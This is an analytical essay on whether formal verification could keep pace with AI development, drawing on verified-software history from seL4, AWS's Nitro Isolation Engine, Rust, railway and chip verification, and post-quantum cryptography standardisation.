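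The part about tools is less certain. Hoare estimated that faster computers and better algorithms had improved automated proof about a trillion-fold between 1969 and 2009. Even after that improvement, the tools had only reached the point where verification researchers found it easier to use them than not to. AI may be different because it can also do the creative part of a proof. Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it now does. But AI that writes proofs can also write ordinary code and help train the next model. The gap will therefore narrow only if AI reduces the work of proof faster than it reduces the work of train-first development.

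Omohundro also disputes premise 3, and blames the 1979 paper for setting back computer science by decades. The paper is unlikely to be the main cause of the delay, because Hoare already expected in 1968 that industry would not widely use his methods until after he retired, which he did in 1999.

One critic objected that specifying that a program resists attack is much easier than specifying that it never harms anything else. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a distant database, and the proof checker doesn't have the code of every system the program could reach. Omohundro's main answer is to verify the infrastructure too, so that the database has no such bug. This makes the goal clearer but much bigger, and Omohundro expects the period before the old systems are replaced to be very hard.

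### Does engineering usually come before theory?

A separate online debate about whether AI safety needs theorems at all produced a broader version of the argument. One participant pointed out that central banks existed for centuries before macroeconomics, and that people gambled for millennia before anyone worked out probability theory. But theory sometimes comes first, as when Gödel, Church and Turing worked out much of the theory of computation before anyone built a modern computer.

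Lists like this are weak evidence about pace, because in most of the examples nobody was trying to do the theory first. The debate included one case where the two approaches competed. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, launched quickly and lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and security failures. A group that split from its team started Cardano, which put research and formal verification first, and it has not overtaken Ethereum. The participant who raised this warned that Ethereum may simply have benefited from being first. But a developer who waits for theory gives up being first, so this seems to support the argument.

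The post's author defended theorems mainly for cases where developers can't learn from failure, either because AI improves too suddenly or because no one could recover from the first serious failure. If AI improves gradually, evidence from each generation of systems might be a better guide than theory. An opponent replied that anyone who expects only one attempt should work on getting more attempts. The disagreement is therefore largely about how suddenly AI will become dangerous, which the history of software can't settle.

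### Cryptography: years of analysis before use

Premise 1 depends on verified software being the right comparison. Cryptography is an obvious alternative, because cryptographers normally publish a design and let others analyse it before anyone relies on it.

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for encryption and signature schemes that could resist quantum computers. It received 82 submissions, of which 69 became first-round candidates and 26 reached the second round (NIST, 2024). By 2020 seven finalists and eight alternates remained. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, about eight years after the call (NIST, *PQC Standardization Process*, 2017).

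A later competition shows how waiting can help. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed HAWK, a digital signature scheme, among the nine. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halved the "block size" an attacker needs, and they withdrew the scheme the next day. The work required grows exponentially with block size, so an attack that once took 2¹²⁸ steps would take roughly 2⁶⁴. No production system was affected.

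However, cryptographers don't fully understand their schemes before using them either. A typical security proof shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. The attack on HAWK solved the scheme's underlying problem with less computation than expected, so the proof did not protect it. Leiden University (2026) explains that researchers gain confidence in a scheme as it survives more attacks. Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, asks the public to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs. This public review is quite similar to the social process that De Millo and colleagues admired in mathematics.

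TLS is a useful case because engineers developed it both ways. They deployed the earlier versions, then patched them as attacks appeared. Van der Merwe's *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* describes how a series of attacks after 2008, along with pressure for efficiency, led the standards group to adopt "analysis-prior-to-deployment" for version 1.3. *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2016) is one of the analyses done before that version's release. The group adopted this approach only after long experience with versions deployed without such prior analysis, and people used those versions while they waited for 1.3.

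Cryptography shows that a commercially important field can wait years for analysis, but it has advantages that developers of general-purpose AI mostly lack. Its designs are short enough for a few experts to study completely, and researchers largely agree on what counts as breaking one. Users also need a common standard to communicate, so a company gains little by rushing ahead alone. The comparison fits small parts of the safety proposals, such as proof checkers and hardware that accepts only approved code, much better than it fits whole AI systems. Verified software is still the closer match for large systems that must meet a written specification.

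## Where verified software has been adopted, and why there

Nobody has measured what share of the world's software is formally verified. We have to rely on surveys and individual cases to judge premise 2, that verified software has stayed rare although people knew its benefits.

### What the surveys found

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 prominent specialists to answer 30 questions, and 130 did. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, developing and checking systems. They include full proofs, model checking and, on the organisers' reading, type checking. Only 3 percent of the experts called the impact on industrial software development a success, while 64 percent called it a partial success and 29 percent a partial failure. About a quarter thought formal methods were ready for extensive use in industry. Since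 the respondents had built careers on the subject, their modest verdict is fairly strong evidence that formal methods had not been widely adopted. The organisers add that success stories for fully proof-based techniques are "isolated".

The experts also chose obstacles from a list. The most common choice, at 72 percent, was engineers' lack of training, and 58 percent chose managers' lack of awareness of formal methods. Only 27 percent chose high cost without an immediate benefit, and 18 percent chose slowness to market. These answers count against the second half of premise 2, because managers who have never heard of a technique can't know its benefits. They also count somewhat against premise 3, in which the obstacles are cost, scaling and specification. However, lack of training is partly a cost, since a company that wants proofs must train people or hire them, and specialists may prefer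 to blame other people's education rather than their own methods. Most of the experts expected the investment to pay off, but only 15 percent expected this immediately.

Practitioners outside this circle seem to hold similar views. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America. They found that intention to use formal methods was growing, but that respondents rated the methods poorly for ease of use.

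For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, a later study focused on proofs about code, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who do this work and analysed 29 of the interviews. Ten of the 29 raised costs and benefits as a barrier, one of them calling verification "ridiculously expensive", and 19 said the expertise required holds back adoption. These criticisms came from a group we would expect to be enthusiastic, since more than half of the 30 develop verification tools. When discussing where proofs are worthwhile, 22 mentioned critical software, 11 well-defined requirements, eight wide use, six size and complexity, and four code that seldom changes. These counts show only what people brought up, so a low number doesn't mean the others disagreed.

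Reviews of deployed verified software cover few projects. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) asked whether proofs are confined to a few expensive, life-critical projects. They reviewed 32 projects, according to Meyer in *New preprint*. Chiari (2025) describes industrial use of formal methods as siloed, with few and sometimes anecdotal successes. The list of 32 is not complete, but software that has only been tested is too common for anyone to attempt a similar list. The first half of premise 2 therefore looks right for full proofs.

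### Chips, trains and aircraft

In 1994 Intel's customers learned that its new Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly. The chip used a table to choose each digit of a quotient, and five of the roughly one thousand entries that should have held a value were empty. As a result, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years, but it could not patch the chips it had sold, and it took a charge of $475 million, largely to replace them.

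Division is also unusually easy to specify. The quotient *q* and remainder *r* of *a* divided by *b* must satisfy *a* = *qb* + *r*, with *r* small enough that *q* is the correctly rounded answer. A standard published in 1985 fixed the rounding rules. Chip makers began to prove such properties routinely after the Pentium error. In 2009 Intel's engineers reported that proof had become the main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that executes basic instructions, and that they had entirely stopped the usual coverage-driven testing of that part. The work took about twenty person-years, but it replaced a large testing effort, which is probably why it could compete. In the survey by Garavel and colleagues, several comments described the gap between research and practice in hardware companies as virtually zero.

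Railway engineers had similar reasons. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and its engineers used the B method to develop the safety-critical software. They started with an abstract description of the system and its rules, including one that two trains may never occupy the same stretch of track. They then refined the description in stages, proving each one, and translated the last stage into about 86,000 lines of code. So a proved program can be quite large if its designers plan for the proof from the start.

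Rail and aviation also have standards that give credit for proofs. The 2011 edition of EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, "highly recommends" formal methods at the two most demanding safety levels. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, explains how manufacturers can use formal analysis as evidence in place of some tests. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs. Neither document makes proofs compulsory, but manufacturers in these industries must produce extensive evidence of safety anyway, so the extra cost of a proof is smaller for them than for a maker of phone apps. Nearly all the experts in the 2020 survey thought formal methods make certification easier, but 47 percent listed poor integration with standard certification processes as an obstacle.

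Companies also use formal methods where failures are unlikely to kill anyone. ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, needs those machines to run reliably and consistently. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, ASML's Ivo ter Horst explains that the company model-checks the specified behaviour of its machines and then generates equivalent code automatically.

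### Cryptography inside web browsers

A browser agrees on secret keys with a website by doing arithmetic on very large numbers. One popular scheme, Curve25519, works with remainders after division by 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers don't fit into a 64-bit register, so programmers often split each one into five pieces of 51 bits. If a product exceeds 2²⁵⁵, the code multiplies the part above the lowest 255 bits by 19 and adds the result to those lowest bits, because 2²⁵⁵ and 19 leave the same remainder. The code also has to carry from one piece to the next before any piece overflows. A missing carry may cause wrong results for so few inputs that random tests never reveal it, although an attacker might find such an input.

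Experts used to write most fast code for cryptographic arithmetic by hand, and sometimes made mistakes that weakened security. Fiat Cryptography introduced a specialised compiler that turns a readable mathematical description into efficient code, and proved that this code always computes the right function. A developer who needs arithmetic for a different prime number can run the compiler again without writing a new proof. All the major browsers now use Fiat Cryptography to build parts of their libraries for secure connections. Its output was at first slower than the best hand-written code, and a later project, CryptOpt, set out to close that gap.

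Browser makers could adopt the code without learning to use a proof assistant. This matters because, as one interviewee told Brugger and colleagues, "you cannot ask engineers to change completely" how they work. Another described engineering teams that refused generated code because it looked horrible. Low-level arithmetic code is probably an exception because engineers seldom need to read or change it.

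### Checking designs at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers the best-known evidence that formal methods can speed up development. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), Brooker and Desai, both AWS employees at the time, describe 15 years of experience there and claim that these practices enable "faster development cycles".

In most of the work they describe, engineers check a system's design. They write a model of the system in TLA+, a mathematical specification language, or in P, which represents a system as state machines that send each other messages, and then run a model checker on it. AWS took up P partly because many of its engineers struggled with TLA+. The team behind S3, AWS's storage service, used P when it changed the service so that anyone who reads a file gets the latest version. The model checker found several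 design errors before they could reach customers.

The gains in speed come from changes that a careful engineer might have considered too risky without a proof. Engineers on the Aurora database modelled the procedure by which separate machines agree to save a transaction. They saw a way to shorten it from two network round trips to one and a half, and could check that the shorter version was still safe. A different team rewrote the code for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, to run up to 94 percent faster on one of Amazon's processors, and proved the faster code correct.

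Brooker and Desai base their claim about speed on experience and examples, not on a comparison of delivery times for similar projects with and without formal methods. They also say that random testing and deliberate fault injection help. The article is good evidence that checking a design can be worth the effort, but weaker evidence about full proofs, which they recommend mainly for critical security boundaries.

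Even where AWS uses formal verification, it often doesn't verify the whole program. Cedar, for example, is a language for writing rules about who may access what. Its developers proved security properties of a version written in Dafny, a language with built-in support for proofs. Customers run a separate version written in Rust, which the developers test by checking that it gives the same answers as the Dafny version.

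### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since put software with a much more ambitious proof into production. Cloud providers run several customers' virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, on one physical server, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. AWS has used its Nitro Hypervisor since 2017 but did not design it with proofs in mind. Besides the code that isolates customers, it contains device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS.

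The engineers therefore moved the isolation work into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. They followed John Rushby's 1981 proposal for a "separation kernel" that enforces boundaries between compartments and leaves all other decisions to other software. The hypervisor still chooses which virtual machines to create, move and schedule (Amazon Science, *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*). But it can no longer access a customer's memory directly. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting on it.

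AWS announced the engine in December 2025. At that point, its models and proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle came to about 260,000 lines (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). By June 2026, when the engine became generally available on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, the models and proofs had grown to about 330,000 lines, comparable in scale to seL4's.

The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust that excludes advanced features that are hard to reason about. They gave each operation a contract, which states what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterward. For example, a virtual processor must already be on to request that the engine switch it on, so the contract specifies that the engine returns the error "already on" and changes nothing else. The proof works backward through the code to find the weakest condition that guarantees the promised result,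 then shows that the contract's starting condition implies it. The proof also establishes that the operation finishes, doesn't crash and makes no memory errors.

A correct operation could still leak information, so confidentiality needs a separate proof. The engineers had to show that if an observer can't tell two system states apart, the observer still can't after the system takes the same step from both. To see how this can fail, suppose two machines have the same public number but different private numbers. If a program sets the public number to 1 only when the private number is 0, the machines may look different afterward, and the observer would then learn something about the private numbers. The proof permits a few deliberate disclosures and rules out all others. The engineers proved integrity separately, by showing that an operation on one virtual machine doesn't change the private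 state of any other.

All of this rests on assumptions, including that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*) and that the team's models are accurate (Mulligan). Mulligan's announcement refers to correct behaviour for "all operations", but a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues gives a narrower list. The proofs cover the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utilities and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. They do not yet cover the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which tells a virtual machine when something needs its attention. Saidi says that AWS plans to extend the proofs and to let outsiders inspect them and the source code.

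The engine shows that a large company will pay for a proof comparable to seL4's and use it in a mainstream commercial product. It is weaker evidence on whether proofs can keep pace, because AWS had already been selling unproved isolation for almost nine years when it introduced the engine. It is also little guide to what customers would pay, because the engine is always on and they don't have to choose it.

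### Ethereum against Cardano

The competition between the blockchains Ethereum and Cardano tests the market more directly. Ethereum went live in 2015, and people could immediately write programs for it that hold and transfer money. One early program, an investment fund called The DAO, paid out withdrawals before it updated the customer's balance. In 2016 an attacker's program used this flaw to request the same withdrawal repeatedly and took about $60 million.

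Cardano, the research-first rival, started its network in 2017 but didn't support general programs of this kind until September 2021, six years after Ethereum. In early December 2025, Ethereum's currency was worth roughly $350 billion in total and Cardano's roughly $15 billion. The gap in use was even wider, with tens of billions of dollars deposited in Ethereum's financial applications and at most a few hundred million in Cardano's.

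Ethereum's head start probably explains much of this, since users attract developers, whose applications attract more users. Cardano is also not a fully proved system, so the comparison tests a research-first culture more than it tests proofs. It covers only one pair of competitors, and currency prices reflect speculation as well as usefulness.

Ethereum's developers turned to proofs in 2020, when they had specialists verify the deposit contract. Proof suited this program because it was short, would hold very large sums, and could not be changed after launch.

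### The weak form that spread

Premise 2 looks much less convincing if we count weaker guarantees. Millions of programmers rely on type checking without thinking of it as formal verification. One expert surveyed by Garavel and colleagues complained that people usually rename a formal-methods tool once it succeeds.

Rust takes type checking further. In C, a program can free a piece of memory and then keep using it by mistake, which is a common source of security holes. In Rust, every value has one owner, which can lend it to many readers or to one writer, but not to both at once. The compiler rejects code in which a loan might outlast the value. Programmers can turn off some of these checks in sections they mark as unsafe. Otherwise, they get the guarantee each time they compile, without writing any proofs.

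According to Google, memory errors fell from 76 percent of vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system, in 2019 to less than 20 percent in 2025. In November 2025 it reported finding one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and it had fixed that one before release. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines. The exact ratio means little, because it depends on a single case and compares new code with old. Google also found that changes written in Rust spent 25 percent less time in review than changes in C++, and that engineers undid them about a quarter as often. Rust seems to have been faster to work with as well as safer, although teams that choose it may differ in other ways.

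Theory and practice overlapped in Rust's development. Its designers drew on decades of research into type systems, but they released the first stable version in 2015, and it was 2018 before researchers published a machine-checked proof that the core of the type system works. The guarantee is also narrow, since a Rust program can be free of memory errors and still send money to the wrong account.

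So full proofs have stayed rare, while weak guarantees that require little extra work from programmers have spread widely. For AI, the equivalent of Rust would be an automatic check, built into the tools developers already use, that rules out one kind of bad behaviour.

### Which conditions an advanced AI meets

The table lists the conditions that recur across the successes and shows whether a leading AI model would meet them if the goal were to prove the whole model safe.

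| Condition | Where it helped | Does a leading AI model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small | AWS split the isolation engine from a larger hypervisor | No. It has billions of weights or more |
| Stable | The arithmetic of Curve25519 does not change | No. Developers often replace models within months |
| Shared by many users | Browser makers and cloud providers spread the cost over huge numbers of people | Yes |
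| Easy to specify | Division, or keeping two virtual machines apart | Only for narrow properties |
| Costly to get wrong | Intel's $475 million charge; train collisions | Yes, though much of the cost may fall on people other than the developer |
| Credited by a standard | Rail and aviation | Not in any comparable way so far |

The conditions that AI meets are reasons to want a proof. Whether anyone can produce one depends largely on a system's size, stability and ease of specification, and AI systems are large, change often and are hard to specify. This supports premise 4, that the obstacles are at least as strong for AI.

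The list of conditions comes from successes, and we don't know how many small, stable and critical programs nobody has proved correct. There are probably a lot of them, in which case meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee adoption. Some conditions are also flexible. The software for Line 14 wasn't small, and AWS's storage service changes constantly, but its engineers could check the design of one important procedure.

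AWS may offer the most useful precedent for AI. Its hypervisor was too complicated to verify, so AWS moved the dangerous powers into a small component and proved properties of that component. A developer could do the same with the software that confines an AI system, controls its access to files and networks, or checks proofs it has written. These programs can be small and stay the same when the model changes, and their specifications are fairly clear.

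This works for AWS because every access to a customer's memory has to pass through the engine, and the engine can determine whether to allow it. A similar component could stop an AI system from opening a forbidden network connection, but it could not determine whether the advice the system gives over a permitted connection will hurt the person who follows it.

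## What proofs cost and how the cost grows with size

According to premise 3, verified software stayed rare because proofs were expensive, scaled badly and needed specifications that were hard to write. The seL4 kernel is the best test of the claims about cost and scaling, because its developers kept unusually detailed records from 2004 onward and published the figures.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, finished the kernel's first full proof in 2009. According to the group's *Proof Statistics* page, seL4 then had 8,700 lines of C. The proof covered 7,500 of them and was about 200,000 lines long.

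### What the published totals count

Klein and colleagues give the most careful breakdown. Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years (a person-year is one person's full-time work for a year), and verifying it took 20.5. Nine of those went into tools and proof libraries that other projects could reuse, and half a person-year went into formal specifications. The proof itself took the remaining 11, with eight spent showing that the detailed specification refines the top-level one and three showing that the C code refines the detailed one.

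Other published totals count different things:

- About 20 person-years is the verification alone, including the reusable tools.
- *Proof Statistics* gives 25 for design, documentation, programming and verification together.
- Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, also gives 25, but for verification alone. This includes exploratory work and models that the team never used in the final proof. About 12 of the 25 went into verifying the kernel itself.
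- Some early coverage gave 25 to 30, which is probably the same broad count with a margin added.

These numbers are easy to misuse. A 2012 article claimed that developing a system this way costs about 25 times as much as developing one without verification or testing. Toby Murray (2015), who worked on the proofs, could see how someone might reach that figure by comparing the 25 person-years often quoted for seL4 with the one person-year a very simple kernel might take. Murray recommended using the 2014 breakdown instead.

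Klein and colleagues expect they could verify a similar new kernel in about six person-years, or eight including the programming. *Proof Statistics* likewise estimates that a repeat would take under 10 person-years. Both figures are forecasts by the people who did the work the first time, and both assume that the tools already exist.

### How many times more work?

The effort multiplier depends on which baseline we compare seL4 with. One baseline is the 2.2 person-years the team spent writing the kernel. Another is the estimate of about four person-years from SLOCCount, a program that predicts conventional development effort from the number of lines of code. A third is the roughly six person-years a university team in Karlsruhe spent building Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the same family, without proofs.

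| Effort with proof, in person-years | Divided by writing seL4 (2.2) | Divided by the SLOCCount estimate (about 4) | Divided by Pistachio (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything: 22.7 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Without the reusable tools: 13.7 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Forecast for a repeat: 8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Dividing by 2.2 probably overstates the relative effort of the proof, because the kernel wasn't really finished at that point. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code, and another 144 turned up during the proof. A team without a proof would have had to find those bugs some other way or ship the kernel with them.

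The developers' own summaries fall within this range. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) puts the cost at about five times that of good conventional engineering for embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). *Proof Engineering* (Klein, 2016) gives a factor of two to three.

The top row is the most relevant to AI built from theory, because most of the necessary tools don't exist yet. Even that row may understate the effort, since the seL4 team was building a kernel, a kind of program it already understood.

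### Cost per line

Klein and colleagues estimated that the whole project cost $362 per line of code and that repeating it would cost $127 per line. Klein had earlier estimated about $700 per line for all 25 person-years and $230 for a repeat. Both repeat estimates are based on around eight person-years of work, so most of the difference between them must come from the assumed cost of a year's work or the assumed number of lines.

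Ordinary embedded software cost much less, with common estimates of $20 to $40 per line at the time. At the labor rate behind the $362 figure, SLOCCount's estimate of four person-years for a conventional kernel would come to about $64 per line.

But seL4 was cheap compared with other software that has to meet very high security standards. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has levels up to EAL7. Developing and certifying software to EAL6, the second-highest level, costs $1,000 per line by an industry rule of thumb. (The team's first paper misprinted this as $10,000.) Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof that connects the design to the code. Klein admits the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification involves more than verification and mostly concerns security rather than full correctness.

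So proofs were too expensive for most software but competitive where customers already paid for very high assurance. This mostly supports premise 3 and fits the pattern of adoption in aviation, rail and cloud security.

The cost of the proof can't fully explain seL4's limited uptake, because the kernel and its proofs are open source and free to new users. According to Heiser's 2026 article *seL4*, usability was the biggest barrier until recently. The kernel comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and designing a good system on top of it takes rare expertise. Most successful deployments involved either seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of the creators' university. Operating systems that are built on seL4 and easier to use have since appeared, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024.

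### The case that verified software can become cheaper

In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude, Gernot Heiser, who leads the research group, argued that if verified software cost only two to three times as much as ordinary software, better tools could plausibly close the gap. Verified software would then be cheaper over its lifetime, because nobody would have to look for programming errors after release.

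The main tool was Cogent, a programming language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C matches the Cogent source. People only have to prove that the Cogent program meets its specification. The compiler's proof removes the kind of work that took three person-years for seL4. Cogent also automatically enforces some properties that the seL4 team had to prove by hand.

Heiser's group wrote a file system in Cogent and verified two of its operations. One had 300 lines of code and needed 5,700 lines of proof, while the other had 200 lines and needed 1,800. The effort was 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, compared with 1.4 for seL4.

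This evidence is encouraging but limited. The two operations are tiny, and a file system is easier to divide into parts than a kernel. Cogent's file systems also used about twice as much processor time as hand-written C. Heiser did not think Cogent would suit seL4, because much of the kernel would have been in separate C libraries that would still need verifying by hand.

Heiser was confident of closing the gap "in a few years". In the same period, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* that "affordability is no longer a barrier to security". Some of them worked for General Dynamics, a defence company that planned to put seL4 in its products. Heiser's forecast was too optimistic, at least for kernels. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* still described verification as slower than software development, and Heiser wrote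 that only highly reusable software could justify as much effort as seL4's proof took.

### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

People often compare verification projects by their *proof-to-code ratio*, the lines of proof per line of code. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser calls this ratio meaningless and gives sorting as an example.

Suppose we want to prove that a program sorts a list of numbers. We could prove that the output has the right length and is in ascending order, but a program that ignores the numbers it is given and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet both conditions. We could also require every number in the output to come from the input, but a program that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. To rule that out, we must prove that each number appears equally often in the input and the output. Each added requirement makes the proof longer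 but leaves a correct program unchanged, so the ratio of proof to code rises as the guarantee gets stronger.

Heiser also gives the sizes of several verified systems, and the table shows four of them in thousands of lines. The last column is the proof's size divided by the square of the specification's size, since proofs seem to grow roughly in proportion to that square.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
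|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

SeKVM's proof looks three times as efficient as seL4's by the usual ratio, but seL4 does slightly better in the last column. Ironclad does well on both measures, probably because automatic solvers did much of the proving, whereas people wrote the other three proofs largely by hand. The figure for seL4 is 165,000 lines rather than 200,000 because Heiser excludes machine-generated lines.

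Heiser has a stake in this argument, since the usual ratio makes seL4 look worst, and he warns against concluding much from so few systems. But the sorting example is convincing without the table. It is also a reason not to infer much from the 330,000 lines of models and proofs behind Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine.

A fair comparison would require knowing what each team proved, how large the specification was, how much of the proof people wrote by hand, and whether the total includes reusable libraries. Ideally, two teams would prove the same properties of the same program.

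### Doubling the specification, quadrupling the work

*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared effort with proof length in nine projects connected with seL4. The relationship was strong and linear, so a proof twice as long took roughly twice as much work. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports data in which length accounts for about 91 percent of the variation in effort between projects.

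A proof's length grows much faster than the size of the statement it proves. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof. The lemmas came from seL4 and two other large software projects, and their proofs totalled about 215,000 lines. The team measured the size of each statement by counting the distinct definitions it involves, and found that proof length grew with the square of this number. A statement twice as large therefore needs a proof about four times as long, which takes about four times as much work.

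This might happen because each new operation in a kernel can add an *invariant*, a rule that must always hold, and every operation has to preserve every invariant. If each operation adds one invariant, a kernel with 10 operations has 10 × 10 = 100 things to prove, and a kernel with 20 has 400. In seL4, invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the larger of the two refinement proofs.

The quadratic rule is best treated as approximate. In most of the projects, it fits well only after the researchers remove definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. A later study of an archive of proofs found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software proofs were among the best fits. Matichuk and colleagues also compared lemmas within projects, whereas Heiser applies their result to the specifications of whole systems. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* acknowledges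 that nobody has fully established the link between the two.

If the rule does hold for whole systems, keeping pace would become much harder as systems grow. If the effort of writing a program grows in proportion to its size, a program ten times as large would take ten times the effort to write but a hundred times the effort to prove, so the effort multiplier would rise tenfold. Paul Christiano hoped instead for a safety method whose overhead becomes a smaller share of the total as projects grow.

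### When splitting a system helps

Engineers usually deal with large systems by dividing them into parts. Suppose proving a statement of size *s* takes *s*² units of effort. A statement of size 1,000 then takes 1,000,000 units. If we can divide it into ten independent parts of size 100, each part takes 10,000 units and the total is 100,000. In general, dividing a statement into *k* equal and independent parts reduces the effort from *s*² to *k* × (*s*/*k*)² = *s*²/*k*.

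Real parts interact, so a statement about one part has to mention some of the others. Here is what happens if each of the ten parts needs extra definitions from the other nine:

| Extra definitions per part | Size of each statement | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 150 | 225,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 400,000 |
| 216 | 316 | about 1,000,000 |

The saving disappears once each part needs about a quarter (216) of the 900 definitions in the other parts. This calculation doesn't include the work of proving that the parts behave correctly together.

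Heiser thinks splitting seL4 is very unlikely to make it take less work to verify, because almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else. He describes a microkernel as what is left after all the easy parts have been removed.

But a verified kernel can make other software easier to split. Heiser's group is building an operating system called LionsOS on top of seL4, mostly from components of fewer than 500 lines. The kernel lets components affect one another only through fixed channels, so the group can verify each one separately. Early attempts suggest that automatic tools can do much of this verification, and the group expects to finish in 2027. If this works, developers could face the quadratic growth in proof effort only once, for the small kernel that separates the other components.

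Later proofs can also build on earlier ones. Once Klein and colleagues had shown that the code matched the specification, they could prove some security properties from the much simpler specification alone. Proving that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, roughly a tenth of what the team would have expected working directly on the code.

For AI, the important question is therefore whether a system can be divided into parts with limited connections between them. The software around a model may well be divisible in this way. It is much harder to see how to divide a trained network, because nobody designed its connections to keep parts separate.

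### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program, so a change to the program may require a change to the proof. Klein and colleagues describe several cases:

| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | One day | Less than about a week |
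| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The size of a code change is a poor predictor of the work needed to update the proof. The team once added single-use permissions for replying to messages, which affected less than 5 percent of the code. But these permissions broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and updating the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort.

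Gerwin Klein (2015) called the upkeep significant but sustainable, and said predicting its cost was "a bit of a black art". The developers could choose changes that suited the existing design. They also didn't have to fix programming errors in the verified code, a common reason for changing ordinary software. But anyone who wanted a verified feature that wasn't already planned had to pay for it, and some experimental features waited a long time for proofs.

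The proofs also take more work to maintain as the kernel runs on more kinds of hardware. Developers who optimise the kernel have to update the proofs for every verified configuration, according to the *seL4 verification roadmap* by Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs. The kernel still has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, but its proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million as the developers have proved more properties and covered more processor types.

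This would be a serious problem for a leading AI developer, which may replace its model within months and is much less free to choose changes that suit a proof.

### Features that are still waiting

The need for proof has also held back seL4's performance and features. In 2014 the verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to deliver a short message, while the best unverified version took 188. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but did not think every small gain was worth another proof. Delays in responding to interrupts were a bigger problem, because they were about ten times as long as seemed achievable. To shorten them, the team would have had to let the kernel pause in the middle of more operations, which would have created more hard-to-prove invariants.

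The clearest example is support for several processor cores, which nearly all modern computers have. An unverified version of seL4 could use more than one processor by 2010, but in 2026 the proofs still apply only when the kernel runs on a single core.

In the conventional multicore design, all the cores share one kernel and its data. Two cores may change the same data at nearly the same time, so a proof has to cover every possible order of their steps. Trustworthy Systems lists an earlier project to verify a multicore version of seL4 as on hold while it looks for funding (*Multicore seL4 Verification*).

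Developers are now working on a *multikernel*, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. McLeod (2022), in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, explains that this design is easier to verify because the copies don't share data, but that programs must handle communication between cores themselves. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules completion for the third quarter of 2028. In 2018, researchers described a version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical real-time tasks. Its C proof should be finished in 2027.

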